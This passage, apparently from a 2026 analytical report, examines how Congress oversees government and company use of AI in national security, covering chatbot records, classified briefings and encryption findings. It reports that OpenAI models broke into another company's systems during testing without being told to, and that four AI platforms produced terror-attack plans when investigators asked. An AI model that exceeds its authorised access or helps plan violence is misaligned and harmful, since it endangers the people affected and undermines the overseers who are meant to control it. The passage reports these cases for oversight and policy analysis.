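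Raskin and Garcia asked the most precise questions. Their letter to Trump followed reports that he had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, and had asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they wanted a briefing by 11 November on the rules for keeping the questions and answers, vendor contracts, security safeguards, who could see the data, and any past incidents.

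The two Democrats also cited a US strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian elementary school, and a case in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified. They presented both as examples of AI misuse, although they wrote only that the public had a right to know "if" faulty advice from a chatbot had led to the strike. A committee would need logs to settle that, because officials who relied on a wrong answer might not remember, or admit, how much it had influenced them. The Democrats argued that the president's exchanges with a chatbot are official records under a 1978 law. The National Archives says federal agency staff should keep AI material they rely on in making decisions, but it lets each agency judge when that applies.

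A briefing on another subject showed that committee staff can request a document only if they know it exists. On 24 November, officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence briefed staff of both intelligence committees on a counterintelligence matter related to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI. Deutscher (2026), citing press accounts, reports that the officials left out the most sensitive information and a classified memo drafted under Rubio's supervision. The staff knew about the memo and asked for a copy.

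### How much openness survives classification

There are good reasons to expect Congress to learn more about AI than it did about interrogation or telephone surveillance. Frontier models come from a handful of rival companies that publish test results, and many thousands of people outside government use some version of the same products. The CIA's interrogation programme had no commercial competitors, and no trade press covered it. Several committees can claim jurisdiction over part of AI policy. Voters also care about AI, and Warner made it a defining issue of his re-election campaign.

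This openness has sometimes let senators respond quickly, without anyone having to brief the intelligence committees first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing, without being told to. Warner and the other senators cited the incident in their August letter as evidence that the government "cannot be passive", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

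Companies can still choose what to discuss. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declined Warren's invitation to testify at the June hearing on AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Warren wanted to question him under oath about whether Nvidia's chips were reaching the Chinese military. Democrats lacked the majority needed to subpoena him.

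Companies can give Congress classified briefings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for House staff. But a company working on a secret programme needs the agency's permission to describe it, and the listener needs access to that programme. The company can explain what its standard model does while saying nothing about the government's version.

A government customer can also give a company reasons to be cautious. In early 2026 the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it insisted on limits for military use. In a March letter, Warner and other senators wrote that the apparent aim was to intimidate companies that might seek similar safeguards (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Warren called the designation apparent retaliation in a separate letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Anthropic's dispute became public and gave Congress something to investigate, but a smaller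 company that depended on one defence contract might have given in quietly.

Events in the second half of 2026 tested whether companies would disclose a serious secret. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break the encryption that protects private messages and bank transfers. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

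The matter stayed secret for months, until the NSA issued a public warning in early December. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

The case for silence was strong, because officials feared that China might steal the work, and an early announcement would have shown attackers where to look before anyone had strengthened their defences. VandeHei calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". But rival companies all kept the secret, so competition alone will not bring such work to Congress's attention. VandeHei does not say whether any committee knew. He also reports that the NSA has examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public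 realised, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. In August the agency's deputy director had said it wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part in testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Outside experts help most when the government uses something close to the public product. The specialists who judged Mythos "not uniquely good" could compare it with other tools they used at work, but they could not have examined a version that a company had altered for the NSA.

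Employees might reveal what their companies do not, as the anonymous sources for the report on engineers at the NSA did. But anyone who leaks classified details risks prosecution, and a complaint made through official channels may reach only the Gang of Eight, as the whistleblower's complaint of February 2026 did.

Involving several committees also helps less when the work is secret. Warner could draw on what he had learned from the NSA in a Banking Committee hearing, but he could not present the evidence there. The Homeland Security and Judiciary committees can demand information about their own subjects, but they may not know that a classified programme involves those subjects.

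Public interest should be harder to suppress, because people can see what ordinary models do. Government investigators recently asked the four most-used AI platforms to plan a terrorist attack in the United States, and all four produced proposals. The incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee is preparing hearings, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. The investigators needed no secret briefing to run that test, but they could not have run it on a model that exists only on a classified network.
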